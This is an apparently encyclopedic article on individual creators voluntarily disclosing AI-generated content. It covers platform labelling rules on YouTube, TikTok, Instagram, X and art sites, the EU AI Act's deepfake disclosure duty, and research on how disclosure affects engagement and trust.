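# Voluntary Self-Disclosure of AI-Generated Content by Individual Creators

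## What self-disclosure is and how far it is voluntary

Self-disclosure of AI-generated content is a creator's own statement that AI made or altered a post. Creators can disclose this through a platform setting, in the caption, or in the content itself, such as with a line of text over a video. The post may be an image, a video, a sound recording or a piece of writing, and the creator may be anyone from a casual user to someone who earns a living from a channel.

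Suppose a woman who posts short weather videos uses a video generator to make a ten-second clip of floodwater running down the main street of a real seaside town. The clip looks like phone footage of a flood that never happened. When she uploads it, the platform offers her a switch that marks it as AI-generated. If she turns the switch on, viewers see a notice with the video. Otherwise, they will probably think the flood was real. Nobody at the platform saw her make the clip, so the platform usually has to rely on her to disclose how it was made.

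### Labels, signals and warnings

An AI label is the notice that viewers see. A creator-applied label appears because the creator declared AI use, and a platform-applied label appears because the platform detected it. Viewers cannot always tell which kind they are seeing. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined the labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. Instagram and TikTok show whether the creator or the platform applied a label, but YouTube does not. This makes it difficult to measure how candid creators are by counting labels, since a labelled post may come from a creator who did not disclose AI use.

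Much of the platforms' detection relies on provenance signals, which are machine-readable evidence of a file's origin. The simplest is metadata, a note in the file that names the tool. Content Credentials, which follow an industry standard called C2PA, are signed metadata that software can check for tampering. An invisible watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that the generator works into the pixels or the sound. The company behind the generator adds these signals, and the creator may not know they are there. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found detectable signals in 15 of them. The platforms stripped most of the signals after upload, although those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read tended to survive. If the platform reads a signal in the flood clip, it adds a label whatever the creator decides.

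A fact-check warning differs from self-disclosure because it concerns whether a claim is true, and someone other than the creator issues it. A genuine photograph of an old flood, captioned as if it were taken this morning, deserves a warning but needs no AI label. If an accurate article about flood risk opens with a realistic AI-generated picture, the creator has AI use to declare even though the article needs no warning.

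### Process labels and harm labels

Researchers distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it may deceive. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested one of each on mock Instagram posts in a German survey experiment. The process label was "AI-generated", with a line explaining that the post contained media generated with artificial intelligence. The harm label was "Misleading", and its explanatory line added that the media "may be misleading". They chose "AI-generated" partly because earlier research in the United States, Mexico and Brazil had found that people considered the term fairly neutral about trustworthiness. Twitter (now X) had used "Misleading" as a label during the COVID-19 pandemic and around US elections.

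Self-disclosure nearly always produces a process label. The weather creator who turns on the disclosure setting is stating how she made her clip, not that it will mislead anyone, and she may sincerely believe it won't. A harm label requires someone to judge the likely effect on viewers, and a creator who thought her own post would mislead them, and cared, could choose not to post it. Platforms and fact-checkers are better placed to apply harm labels, and they can do so without the creator's cooperation.

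### Three degrees of voluntariness

People call self-disclosure "voluntary" in at least three situations, and findings from one may not hold in another.

Some platforms have no rule requiring disclosure. X offers its users a label for AI content but, as Rijsbosch and colleagues found, does not explicitly require them to use it, though it does prohibit certain categories of synthetic media. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025 and found that about a third had no explicit policy on AI-generated content and relied on their general moderation rules. Creators who disclose where no rule exists do so from conviction or because their audience expects it.

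Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all require creators to label certain realistic AI content, though each defines that content differently. These rules rely on creators to disclose truthfully. Disclosure is formally compulsory, but a platform may have no way to enforce the rule against a creator who doesn't label her content. It can threaten to limit the reach of undisclosed posts, but the threat is effective only to the extent that the platform can find them.

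Most of the evidence on self-disclosure comes from platforms with rules of this kind. In the earlier audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, creators rather than platforms had applied most of the labels. Gao and colleagues observe that, except for harmful deepfakes, industry standards and the platforms themselves have largely shaped the rules on how AI content may circulate. Research on voluntary disclosure is therefore usually about creators who are formally required to disclose but trusted to comply, so their choice is not entirely free.

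The remaining situation is a legal duty to disclose that does not apply to many individuals. The European Union has had such a duty since 2 August 2026, and whether it applies to the weather creator depends on how she earns her living.

### The EU rule and the paid creator

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets separate duties for providers and deployers of generative systems. Providers, the companies that put the systems on the market, must mark the output in machine-readable form. Deployers, the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, must disclose any deepfake they produce. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound recording or video made or altered with AI that resembles existing people, animals, things, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

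That definition is wider than the everyday sense of a forged celebrity. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "existing" includes anything that could plausibly exist or have existed. A realistic person who was never born can therefore count, while a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. The creator's intention is irrelevant. What matters is whether the content could mislead the audience she can reasonably foresee, and if that audience includes children or elderly people, a false appearance to them may be enough. A photorealistic flood in a real town, posted publicly with no context, almost certainly qualifies. (For text the duty is much narrower. It covers only AI-generated or manipulated text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it falls away if a human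 has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility.)

The creator can meet the duty by using the platform's existing disclosure switch, provided the resulting label is clear. She cannot rely on the provider's hidden watermark, because viewers cannot perceive it. Creators of satire and obvious fiction must still disclose, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

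The Act exempts individuals who use AI in the course of a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission treats an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it, or is otherwise engaged in a business, trade, occupation or freelance work. Under this test, a creator who receives a monthly share of advertising revenue or regularly takes sponsorships is a professional and must label her deepfakes. Someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media is exempt. The Commission gives this example and repeats it in its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

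The test sets no minimum income and does not depend on audience size. A channel that earns thirty euros a month therefore seems to count as professional, while a hobby account with a million followers and no income can count as personal. The result is less clear for a creator who received a single payment for one viral clip. One payment is not regular income, but an authority might still call the activity freelance work. It is also unclear how to treat a paid creator who posts something private, since the test applies to the activity and not to the person. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle such questions authoritatively.

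The exemption was narrower in the draft guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published for consultation in May. Under the draft, a deepfake did not count as purely personal if a person shared it publicly and it might affect debate on matters of public interest. The draft's example was a resident who makes a deepfake of the town's mayor to criticise local policy and posts it on social media, and who would have to label it. The Commission dropped both the principle and the example from the final text. It kept the remark that an activity must be personal as well as non-professional, so a court could still adopt the stricter reading. Under the final guidelines, however, the unpaid resident appears to have no duty under Article 50.

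This is an odd result for a law that aims to reduce deception. A candle seller who advertises with a realistic AI-generated customer must disclose it, and in principle risks a fine of up to 15 million euros, or for a small business 3% of turnover if that is less. Someone who makes a political deepfake without pay does not have to disclose it, although other laws, such as those on personality rights, may still apply. Rijsbosch and colleagues think that the exemption could cover a large share of the people who post AI content on social media. For anyone it covers, disclosure in Europe still depends on platform rules and conscience, as it did before August 2026. There is also little evidence yet about the creators whom the law does cover. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected their posts at the end of August 2026, when the duty had applied for only four weeks, and creators do not have to label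 deepfakes they made before the duty began.

China's rule is broader as written. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, require users who publish AI-generated content on online platforms to declare it and use the platform's labelling function, with no stated exemption for personal use. If the file's metadata has no machine-readable mark and the platform has only the user's declaration as evidence, it must tell viewers that the content *might* be AI-generated.

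California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by the State of California's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), puts no disclosure duty on individual creators. Its duties fall on AI providers, large platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of cameras and other recording devices. Since 2 August 2026, large providers have had to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a visible one as an option, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

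### Two purposes for one label

Lawmakers and platforms ask for disclosure for two reasons, both listed in the European Commission's guidelines. The first is to inform people that AI made something, so that they can judge it for themselves. The second is to prevent deception, including impersonation, fraud and manipulation at scale. These aims are easy to confuse, but a single label may serve one much better than the other.

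A process label from an honest creator is largely enough to inform viewers. Some viewers want to know whether a person drew the picture or filmed the street, perhaps even when the content is not misleading. Each creator who starts disclosing gives viewers more of this information, and it matters little that others do not disclose.

Preventing deception is harder because the creators who don't disclose are the problem. The label on the weather creator's clip does prevent some false beliefs, which is useful because people often mislead others without meaning to. But a fraudster seeking donations for victims of the same imaginary flood has a strong incentive not to disclose. Other creators' labels might even help him, because viewers used to seeing AI labels may assume that a post without one is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this spillover the implied authenticity effect. If it is large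 enough, a disclosure norm that most creators follow could leave viewers better informed about most of what they see but easier to deceive with the rest.

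## What platforms ask creators to declare

The big video and image platforms wrote their disclosure rules mainly to prevent deception. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Facebook require creators to declare AI use when the result looks or sounds real, but not for most other AI content. Some sites for artists and writers base their rules more on who did the work. A cartoon drawn entirely by AI, which nobody would mistake for reality, can therefore need a declaration on one site but not on another.

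### The upload step

A creator who uploads a video through YouTube Studio, the site's tool for managing a channel, taps Yes or No in a field headed "AI use". YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, a help page current in October 2026, requires a Yes if the creator used AI to make a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, to alter footage of a real event or place, to generate a realistic scene that never occurred, or to create music that is the video's main focus. One of YouTube's examples is a tornado moving towards a real city. A weather creator who posts a realistic AI-generated clip of a flood must also tap Yes.

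YouTube's rule used to cover more than AI. In April 2026, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content* required creators to disclose realistic material that they had made or altered with any editing tool, so someone who faked the flood with ordinary visual effects had to declare it. In May, YouTube reworded its disclosure question to be specifically about AI, as shown by the before-and-after comparison in MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*. The current rule mentions only AI, so that person no longer seems to have to declare the fake. The viewers' label changed from "Altered or synthetic content" to "AI", and a viewer who taps it sees "Made with AI".

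YouTube also changed where the label goes. When it introduced labels in 2024, most appeared in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. Videos on health, news, elections or finance got a more prominent label on the video itself, according to YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*. Placement now depends on how the content looks rather than its subject. Photorealistic AI content may be labeled in the video player, while animated or other non-photorealistic content may be labeled only in the description.

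TikTok has a similar switch, an "AI-generated content" setting that creators can turn on before posting (GearBriefly, 2026). TikTok (2025) requires people to label realistic AI-generated content. The platform had trouble deciding which content the rule should cover, according to *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content*, a case study from the non-profit Partnership on AI. It settled on content that a creator had wholly generated or significantly edited with generative AI. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that the rule did not cover cartoon-style content. When the platform applied the label itself, viewers can also see whether the label came from TikTok's detection or one of its AI tools (TikTok, 2026).

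On Instagram, creators turn on a switch called "Add AI label" while preparing a post, as Alphr's *Steps to Label Your Content as AI on Instagram* explains. Until December 2026, they had to do this only for video and sound. In its April 2026 help pages, Meta, which owns Instagram, Facebook and Threads, required a label on photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio but explicitly exempted images, giving the example of a person riding a bull. *Instagram AI disclosure policy* (Rodrigue, 2026), a guide from the social media software company Hootsuite, still told creators in early November to label realistic video and audio.

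Meta extended its labelling requirement to photorealistic still images on 2 December 2026. Its test, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, is whether someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* describes still images as an addition. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, instead described the change as tougher enforcement of an existing rule that covered all AI content, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's exemption for images in April. Meta did toughen enforcement at the same time, by withholding recommendations from unlabelled posts.

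Instagram now also notifies creators before they post if it detects signs of AI in the file. They can tap the notice to see what Instagram detected and sometimes which tool was responsible. This should help people who did not realise an editing app had used AI on their photo. Viewers see "AI info" (originally "Made with AI") on a declared post. If Meta detects only AI edits, it puts the information in the post's menu, where few people are likely to look.

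X lets creators decide whether to use its AI label. In the policies that Gao and colleagues collected in 2025, X was one of four platforms that did not require users to disclose AI content but said they detected and labelled it themselves. Creators who don't disclose AI content on X therefore break no general disclosure rule, but their posts may still be labelled.

| Platform | What creators must declare | Main exemptions | What viewers see | Source and date |
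|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | AI content that misrepresents real people, events or places; realistic scenes that never happened; AI music as the main focus | Unrealistic content; minor edits; cloning one's own voice | "AI" in the player for photorealistic content; otherwise in the expanded description | YouTube, October 2026; MiniMatters, May 2026 |
| TikTok | Realistic AI-generated content | Cartoon-style content | An AI label with its source: creator, detection or TikTok tool | TikTok, November 2025; TikTok, March 2026; Fortune, May 2024 |
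| Instagram and Facebook | Photorealistic video, realistic audio and, since 2 December 2026, photorealistic images | Cartoons and other stylised content; minor edits | "AI info" on the post | Meta, April 2026; KBY Technologies, December 2026 |
| X | No general duty | Not applicable | An AI label if the creator or X adds one | Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026; Gao and colleagues, 2025 |

### The edges of realism

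Platforms that require disclosure base the requirement mainly on whether a viewer would take the content for a recording of something real, and much less on how much AI was used. YouTube, for example, does not require a creator to disclose that a model wrote her whole script if she reads it to camera herself. It treats scripts, outlines, titles and infographics as production assistance. It also puts thumbnails in this category, which is surprising because many people see a thumbnail without watching the video, and a photorealistic one could mislead them as much as any scene in the video.

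YouTube and Meta's platforms exempt minor edits from disclosure. YouTube defines these as mainly aesthetic changes that don't mislead the viewer "about what actually happened". Both companies give beauty filters, colour correction and background blur as examples. Beauty filters do mislead people about what someone looks like, so the exemption makes sense only if the rule is meant to protect beliefs about events. Another reason may be that so many posts use filters that labelling them all would make the label useless.

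The rules for backgrounds are less clear. YouTube exempts an AI-generated backdrop that simulates a moving car, but requires disclosure of AI-generated extra footage of a real place, such as a surfer in Maui in a promotional travel video. Both show realistic scenery that no camera recorded. The likely reason for the difference is that viewers will treat the travel footage as evidence of what Maui is like, but won't watch the driving scene to learn about the road. That distinction is reasonable, but creators have to work out for themselves how it applies to their own videos.

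The platforms also have different rules for AI-generated voices. YouTube lets creators clone their own voice for voiceovers and dubs without declaring it. Meta's April examples of content that needs a label include a reel with a realistic AI-generated voiceover, with no exception for the creator's own voice. A creator who narrates a video with a clone of her own voice apparently has to declare it on Instagram but not on YouTube.

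The realism test is easier to apply to video than to music, because an AI-generated piano piece isn't a false record of anything unless someone passes it off as a performance. YouTube avoids the problem by requiring creators to disclose any AI music that is the video's main focus. Meta's list includes a song with AI-generated vocals, presumably because listeners would assume the singer was human. An AI instrumental that forms the whole of a video therefore needs a declaration on YouTube but may not need one on Instagram.

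Gao and colleagues found that platforms concerned with realism usually either apply their disclosure rules to images, video and sound or don't specify a medium. A creator who posts an AI-written caption under a real photograph will therefore rarely have anything to declare.

### When the account is the fiction

A label on a single post doesn't tell viewers that the person in an account's other posts is also AI-generated. In spring 2026 Instagram began testing an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts. It was meant for accounts that "regularly create content with AI". Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label* criticised that description as vague about how often and how much. The label added a note to the profile and appeared with the account's posts, except those that already had their own "AI info" label, Social Media Today reported.

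At the end of August, Instagram changed the name of its "AI creator" label to "AI-generated profile" (Hutchinson, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*, 31 August 2026). Users had complained of learning only later that people they had taken to be real were entirely AI-generated, according to Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule*. The old name would not have helped them much, since "AI creator" could also describe a human photographer who uses AI tools.

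The new label is for accounts that feature an AI-generated person, whereas the old one was for accounts whose owners regularly used AI. A landscape artist who generates pictures every day was an obvious candidate for the old label but doesn't need the new one. A fashion account fronted by an AI-generated model does need it, even if a human writes every caption. The weather creator doesn't need it if she presents the videos herself, but she must still label the flood clip.

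The label is also no longer optional in practice, because Instagram notifies accounts that it believes are missing it and can withhold recommendations from them. Creators turn the label on in their profile settings, and it then appears on the profile and beside any post that doesn't already carry an AI label. Facebook followed in December by replacing its own "AI creator" label with "AI-generated Page" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Meta's announcement said that this would make it clearer when a Page features "an AI-generated person rather than a real one" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

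### Platforms that ask who did the work

Platforms that ask creators to disclose AI content most often base the rule on whether the content looks realistic. Of the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues reviewed, 18 had some policy on disclosing or labelling AI content, and 14 of those had rules or recommendations for users. Six of the 14 required disclosure of realistic content: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube. Two more, Behance and Flickr, encouraged creators to disclose but did not require it. Reddit's requirement applied to political advertisements. OnlyFans, a subscription site, and Pixabay, a library of free stock images, required disclosure of all AI-generated content. OnlyFans tells creators to put a clear marker such as "#ai" in the caption, so it doesn't need a special switch for disclosure.

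The remaining platforms are DeviantArt (artwork), Medium (essays and articles) and Pixiv (illustration). Their rules depend on whether a person or a machine made the work, regardless of whether anyone could mistake it for a photograph. Gao and colleagues explain that these sites want to separate machine-made work from human work, so that users can recognise where a piece came from and human creators' rights have some protection. Of a label's two possible purposes, this is much closer to informing people than to preventing deception, although a painter who presents a generated picture as her own painting is also deceiving her audience.

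A rule about authorship needs a cut-off, since many works are partly human. The three sites put it in different places:

- Medium requires writers to disclose any AI-generated text or images, and exempts only assistance such as spell-checking, outlining and fact verification.
- DeviantArt exempts an image if its main focus is the creator's own work and the AI-generated part is small and insignificant.
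- Pixiv requires a label only if AI carried out "all or most of the production process", for example when someone posts the result of a prompt with little or no editing.

A writer who uses a model to draft a third of a story would have to declare it on Medium but probably not on Pixiv, so her honest answers on the two sites could differ.

Platforms don't agree on what "AI-generated" means, and Gao and colleagues found only nine that defined it or a related term. TikTok's definition covers any image, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified, which is far broader than Pixiv's. It is also broader than TikTok's own disclosure requirement, so much of the content it covers doesn't need a label. Creators may also have to search for the rules. Only four platforms (Medium, Patreon, Stack Overflow and TikTok) had a formal policy page that brought together the main points on AI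 content. The others scattered them across terms of service, help pages and news posts.

Some sites restrict AI content, whether or not they also ask creators to disclose it. Medium does not recommend fully AI-generated articles to a wider audience. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, bans AI-generated posts, and Yelp bans reviews written with AI tools. Creators who disclosed AI use on those two sites would be admitting to breaking the rules, so self-disclosure has no real role there. SoundCloud, a music-sharing service, had no disclosure rule in the 2025 policies, but made users responsible for having the legal right to post what they had generated. Pixabay had a disclosure rule and also made users responsible for having that right.

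At least two of the largest platforms have rewritten their policies since 2025, so the counts may be out of date. The split between platforms that ask about realism and those that ask about authorship has probably changed less, because it follows from why people use the sites. People go to Pixiv to see what illustrators can do, and to Instagram at least partly to see what is happening in other people's lives.

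### A portrait and a street scene

Suppose a photographer takes a portrait of a friend and uses an AI tool to smooth the skin and blur the background. She also uses a video generator to make a ten-second clip of people walking through a street market that doesn't exist. She posts both on Instagram, in a YouTube video, and in her Pixiv portfolio.

She doesn't have to declare the portrait on any of the three platforms. Instagram and YouTube both list beauty filters and background blur as minor edits, and on Pixiv the photograph is still mostly her own work. Instagram may still mention the AI edit in the post's menu if it finds a signal from the editing tool. She has to declare the market clip on all three. It is almost identical to one of Meta's examples, a realistic video of people walking around an outdoor market. It also falls under YouTube's rule for realistic scenes that never occurred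 and Pixiv's rule for works produced entirely by AI.

If a creator uses AI to make a realistic clip of a market, Instagram, YouTube and Pixiv all require her to declare it. If she makes the clip in the style of a cartoon, Instagram and YouTube don't require a declaration, because nobody will think the market is real. Pixiv still does, because AI made the whole clip.

If she instead has the AI replace the portrait's blurred background with an Alpine lake that her friend has never visited, the edit is no longer minor in any ordinary sense, and people could easily mistake the result for a holiday photo. She did not have to label it on Instagram in November, but since 2 December she almost certainly has. YouTube probably requires a Yes if the video gives the impression that the friend was at the lake, though its exemption for the car backdrop means that a false background doesn't always require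 one. Pixiv, with its high cut-off, would probably still count the portrait as hers. DeviantArt might not, since the lake is hard to call a small and insignificant component.

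## What disclosure costs the creator

Audiences say they want to know when content is AI-generated, but they don't necessarily reward creators for telling them. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, 76% of US adults thought it extremely or very important to be able to tell AI-generated content from human-made content. Yet in many experiments, people liked a post less or trusted its creator less once they knew AI had been used.

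The disclosure penalty is the difference between how a post does when viewers know that AI made it and how the same post would do if they didn't. A creator can therefore incur this penalty and still gain from using AI. For example, Zhang and Gosline found that people rated AI-generated advertisements above human-made ones and that disclosure reduced this advantage, according to the literature review in *LLM or Human?* (2026).

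### Fewer likes on TikTok

*Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), since published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform began requiring disclosure of AI-generated content. The study covers 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to the Science Says newsletter summary *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*. Posts with an AI disclosure received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement, which includes comments and shares.

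The rule change helps separate the effect of disclosure from other differences between AI posts and other posts. If AI clips are duller than filmed ones, for example, they will get fewer likes even when viewers don't know how they were made. But they would have been just as dull before the rule, when they carried no disclosure. So if AI clips lost likes when the disclosure appeared and other posts did not, dullness can't explain the loss.

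Such a comparison may not isolate how viewers react to disclosure. Creators with the most to lose from disclosing have the most reason to ignore the rule, so the disclosed posts may be the ones that disclosure hurts least. The rule may also have changed what creators post, for instance if they began to use AI only for throwaway clips. And if TikTok's recommendation system showed disclosed posts to fewer people, those posts would lose likes even if no viewer minded the disclosure.

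Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods before they collected the data. Disclosure reduced engagement there too. The researchers chose who saw the disclosure, so neither the creators' decisions nor a recommendation system could have produced the result. This is strong evidence that disclosure itself can reduce the number of likes a creator gets. The 7 or 8% figure is less certain to hold today, because it comes from when TikTok's rule was new and viewers had seen far fewer AI labels.

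### Effort and connection

Carney and colleagues attribute the penalty to a loss of parasocial connection, the one-sided emotional bond that people form with a creator who doesn't know them. They argue that viewers who see an AI disclosure feel less connected, partly because they assume the creator put less effort into the post, and therefore engage less. Science Says reports that people felt 14.5% less connected to creators who used AI and thought those creators had put in 15.6% less effort.

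The researchers also tested more obvious explanations and found that the drop in engagement did not come from doubts about the quality of the content, wariness of artificial content or a general dislike of AI. If they are right, the weather creator can't escape the penalty by making a better flood clip.

In Carney and colleagues' account, low perceived effort makes the creator seem more distant. This differs from the better-known effort heuristic, which *Know Your Author* (2026) describes as the habit of judging a work's quality by how much effort it seems to have taken. Some other research also finds that people's opinion of the creator falls more than their opinion of the work. In an experiment by Rae, which *LLM or Human?* summarises, readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its label mentioned AI, but they thought creators who used AI were less qualified and had made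 less effort.

Disclosure may affect art differently. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less likeable, beautiful, novel and meaningful when they were labelled "AI-generated" than when they were labelled "human-created". If an illustrator on Pixiv discloses that a picture is AI-generated, viewers could therefore think less of the picture as well as feel less connected to the illustrator.

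If perceived effort matters, a disclosure that suggests more effort should harm the creator less. Carney and colleagues tested this with a label that named Photoshop Neural Filters, a set of AI tools in Adobe's photo editor. Participants thought the creator had worked harder than one whose post had a generic AI label, and the difference in parasocial connection disappeared, according to Sherlock Communications. The result supports the explanation but doesn't fully isolate effort, because Photoshop's name also suggests that a person started with a photograph and that AI did only part of the work.

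Science Says suggests telling viewers how long a visual took and why the creator used AI for it. A creator usually can't add this to the platform's own label, which on Instagram just reads "AI info", so she would have to put it in the caption. That may help someone who spent an evening on her clip, but viewers can't check the claim, and someone who spent thirty seconds can write the same caption.

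The penalty may also depend on what followers expect. Science Says cautions that it might not apply to accounts known to be run with AI, because viewers have no reason to assume that a person made each post by hand. Earlier research on what psychologists call the "Replicant Effect" is consistent with this. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* explains that people distrust AI-written content mainly in mixed settings, where they think only some of the content comes from AI. Most social media feeds are mixed in this sense, as is the account of a weather presenter who films most of her videos and generates a few.

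### AI as a tool and AI as the author

Much of what people post is made partly by humans and partly by AI. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer, 2026) therefore compared three labels in two online experiments with 325 and 371 participants. Participants viewed Instagram profiles whose pictures were labeled "human-created", "AI-enhanced" or "AI-generated". The pictures were the same under each label, so only the label could make a difference.

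Both AI labels reduced affective engagement, which is how people responded emotionally, and behavioural engagement, such as their willingness to like or share. The researchers also varied the type of content. Rational posts gave information, for example about what a product does, while emotional posts tried to make viewers feel something, as when a travel influencer shares a sunset. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, gives the approximate fall in emotional engagement for each combination:

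| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 24 percentage points | 46 percentage points |
| Rational | 13 percentage points | 27 percentage points |

Creators lost about twice as much by disclosing full generation as by disclosing enhancement, for both types of post. Wessel told Sørensen that people use social media to connect with each other and react more strongly when the human element seems to disappear. They expect a real person behind a sunset post, but many already get factual information from chatbots. Carney and colleagues describe a similar loss of connection. Wessel's explanation also suggests that the weather creator would lose more by disclosing that AI made a dramatic flood scene than by disclosing that it tidied up her rainfall chart.

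These falls are far larger than the 7 or 8% on TikTok, but the two studies measured different things. Participants in an experiment look at the pictures because the researchers ask them to, whereas someone scrolling through TikTok may never notice the label. People may also feel much less warmly towards a post and still tap "like". Seeger and colleagues compared the AI labels with a label that said "human-created", but most creators choose between an AI label and no label. Part of the gap could therefore come from viewers favouring posts with the human label.

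Carnevale, Benegal and Vincent found that saying they had not used AI helped creative professionals' reputations no more than saying nothing, according to SmarterArticles' *Confess and Pay* (2026). The study measured what people thought of the creator, so labeling a picture as human-made could still affect how people feel about the picture.

In the second experiment, Seeger and colleagues used only emotional content and showed participants the AI label either from the start or after they had looked at the content. Late disclosure reduced the loss of emotional engagement by about 13 percentage points for AI-enhanced posts but made no difference for fully AI-generated ones. Wessel suggests that people who discover late that a post was entirely AI-generated may feel deceived, while in an enhanced post they can still see the human contribution.

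Platforms already disclose some AI use late, since most people who find a label in Instagram's post menu or YouTube's expanded description will have seen the post first. Late disclosure probably suits the creator of a lightly edited portrait. The creator of a wholly generated clip benefits less, unless viewers never find the label. Wessel thinks many viewers won't find it, and says platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook.

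### Why some studies find no loss

Several studies have found that AI labels have little or no effect on engagement. Sherlock Communications reports that in a 2025 experiment with 911 participants, presented at the CHI conference, labels helped people recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. The participants had evidently noticed the labels, so poor visibility can't explain the result. Another 2025 study, quoted by Tubefilter (2026), found that labels that only identified a post as AI-generated had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), by the non-profit AI Forensics, likewise found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, though the creators had mostly chosen for themselves which posts to label.

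Part of the disagreement may come from sample size. Suppose that 20% of viewers would like a post with no label and that the label reduces likes by 7.5%, to 18.5% of viewers. An experiment in which each participant decides whether to like one post would need about 11,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Rating scales and repeated questions reduce that number considerably. Still, an experiment with a few hundred people per group could easily show "no significant change" even if the label caused a loss as large as the one Carney and colleagues found in more than a million posts.

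Researchers also tend to find larger effects when they ask how people feel about a post or its creator than when they ask whether people would share it. People share posts for many reasons, including to laugh at them or to warn a friend, and knowing that AI made the post doesn't remove those reasons. According to the review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that only state an AI origin have little effect on whether people intend to engage with misleading posts, while labels that warn of harm discourage sharing more effectively. An origin label that leaves sharing unchanged may do little against misinformation, but it lets a creator disclose AI use without losing shares.

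The relationship between viewer and creator could also explain some of the results. If AI labels reduce engagement mainly by weakening this relationship, they should matter less when people judge a single post from a stranger, as they often do in experiments. Creators whose audiences follow them for their personality would have the most to lose. The evidence is mixed, however. Sherlock Communications cites research on brand loyalty in which disclosure had weaker negative effects on existing followers than on people with no prior relationship. A single label may do more to keep new viewers from forming a bond than to break an existing one.

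Reputation seems to offer less protection than loyalty. SmarterArticles reports that Carnevale and colleagues found disclosure damaged the standing of both an Academy Award-winning composer and a first-year music student. But their participants were judging a composer's reputation, and people can admire a composer without feeling any personal connection.

Results can differ widely even within one kind of content, such as advertising. The research firm MediaScience tested four ways of labelling AI-generated video ads and found no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. But in August 2026 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, said that AI labels cut clickthroughs by a third, according to MediaPost's *IAB: AI Labeling Cuts Clickthroughs By A Third* (2026). Clicking on an ad takes more commitment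 than watching it, which may account for some of the difference. The IAB also used its figure to argue that ads which pose no risk of deception shouldn't need labels, a position that would benefit its members. Neither result is strong evidence about creators, because viewers usually have a relationship with a creator that they don't have with an ad.

A randomised trial on a real platform would help because it would measure what people do, and creators would not choose which posts carry the label. *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags* registers such a trial on a large knowledge-sharing platform. The trial compares tags such as "Pure AI" and "Human-AI Collaborative" and measures clicks, likes and credibility. Its results might not carry over to personal accounts, because people go to the platform for information, and Seeger and colleagues found a smaller penalty for informative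 posts.

### Trust in people who disclose

The evidence is more consistent on trust. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. In them, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less than people who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that in the same experiments, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer who disclosed it 20% less.

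Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, according to OBHDP (2025), the newsletter of the journal that published the experiments. This suggests that platforms won't prevent the loss of trust just by making disclosure compulsory. Schilke told Ober that openness may earn people some trust, but that they can lose more because of what they reveal.

Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Participants who viewed technology positively also lost trust, though slightly less.

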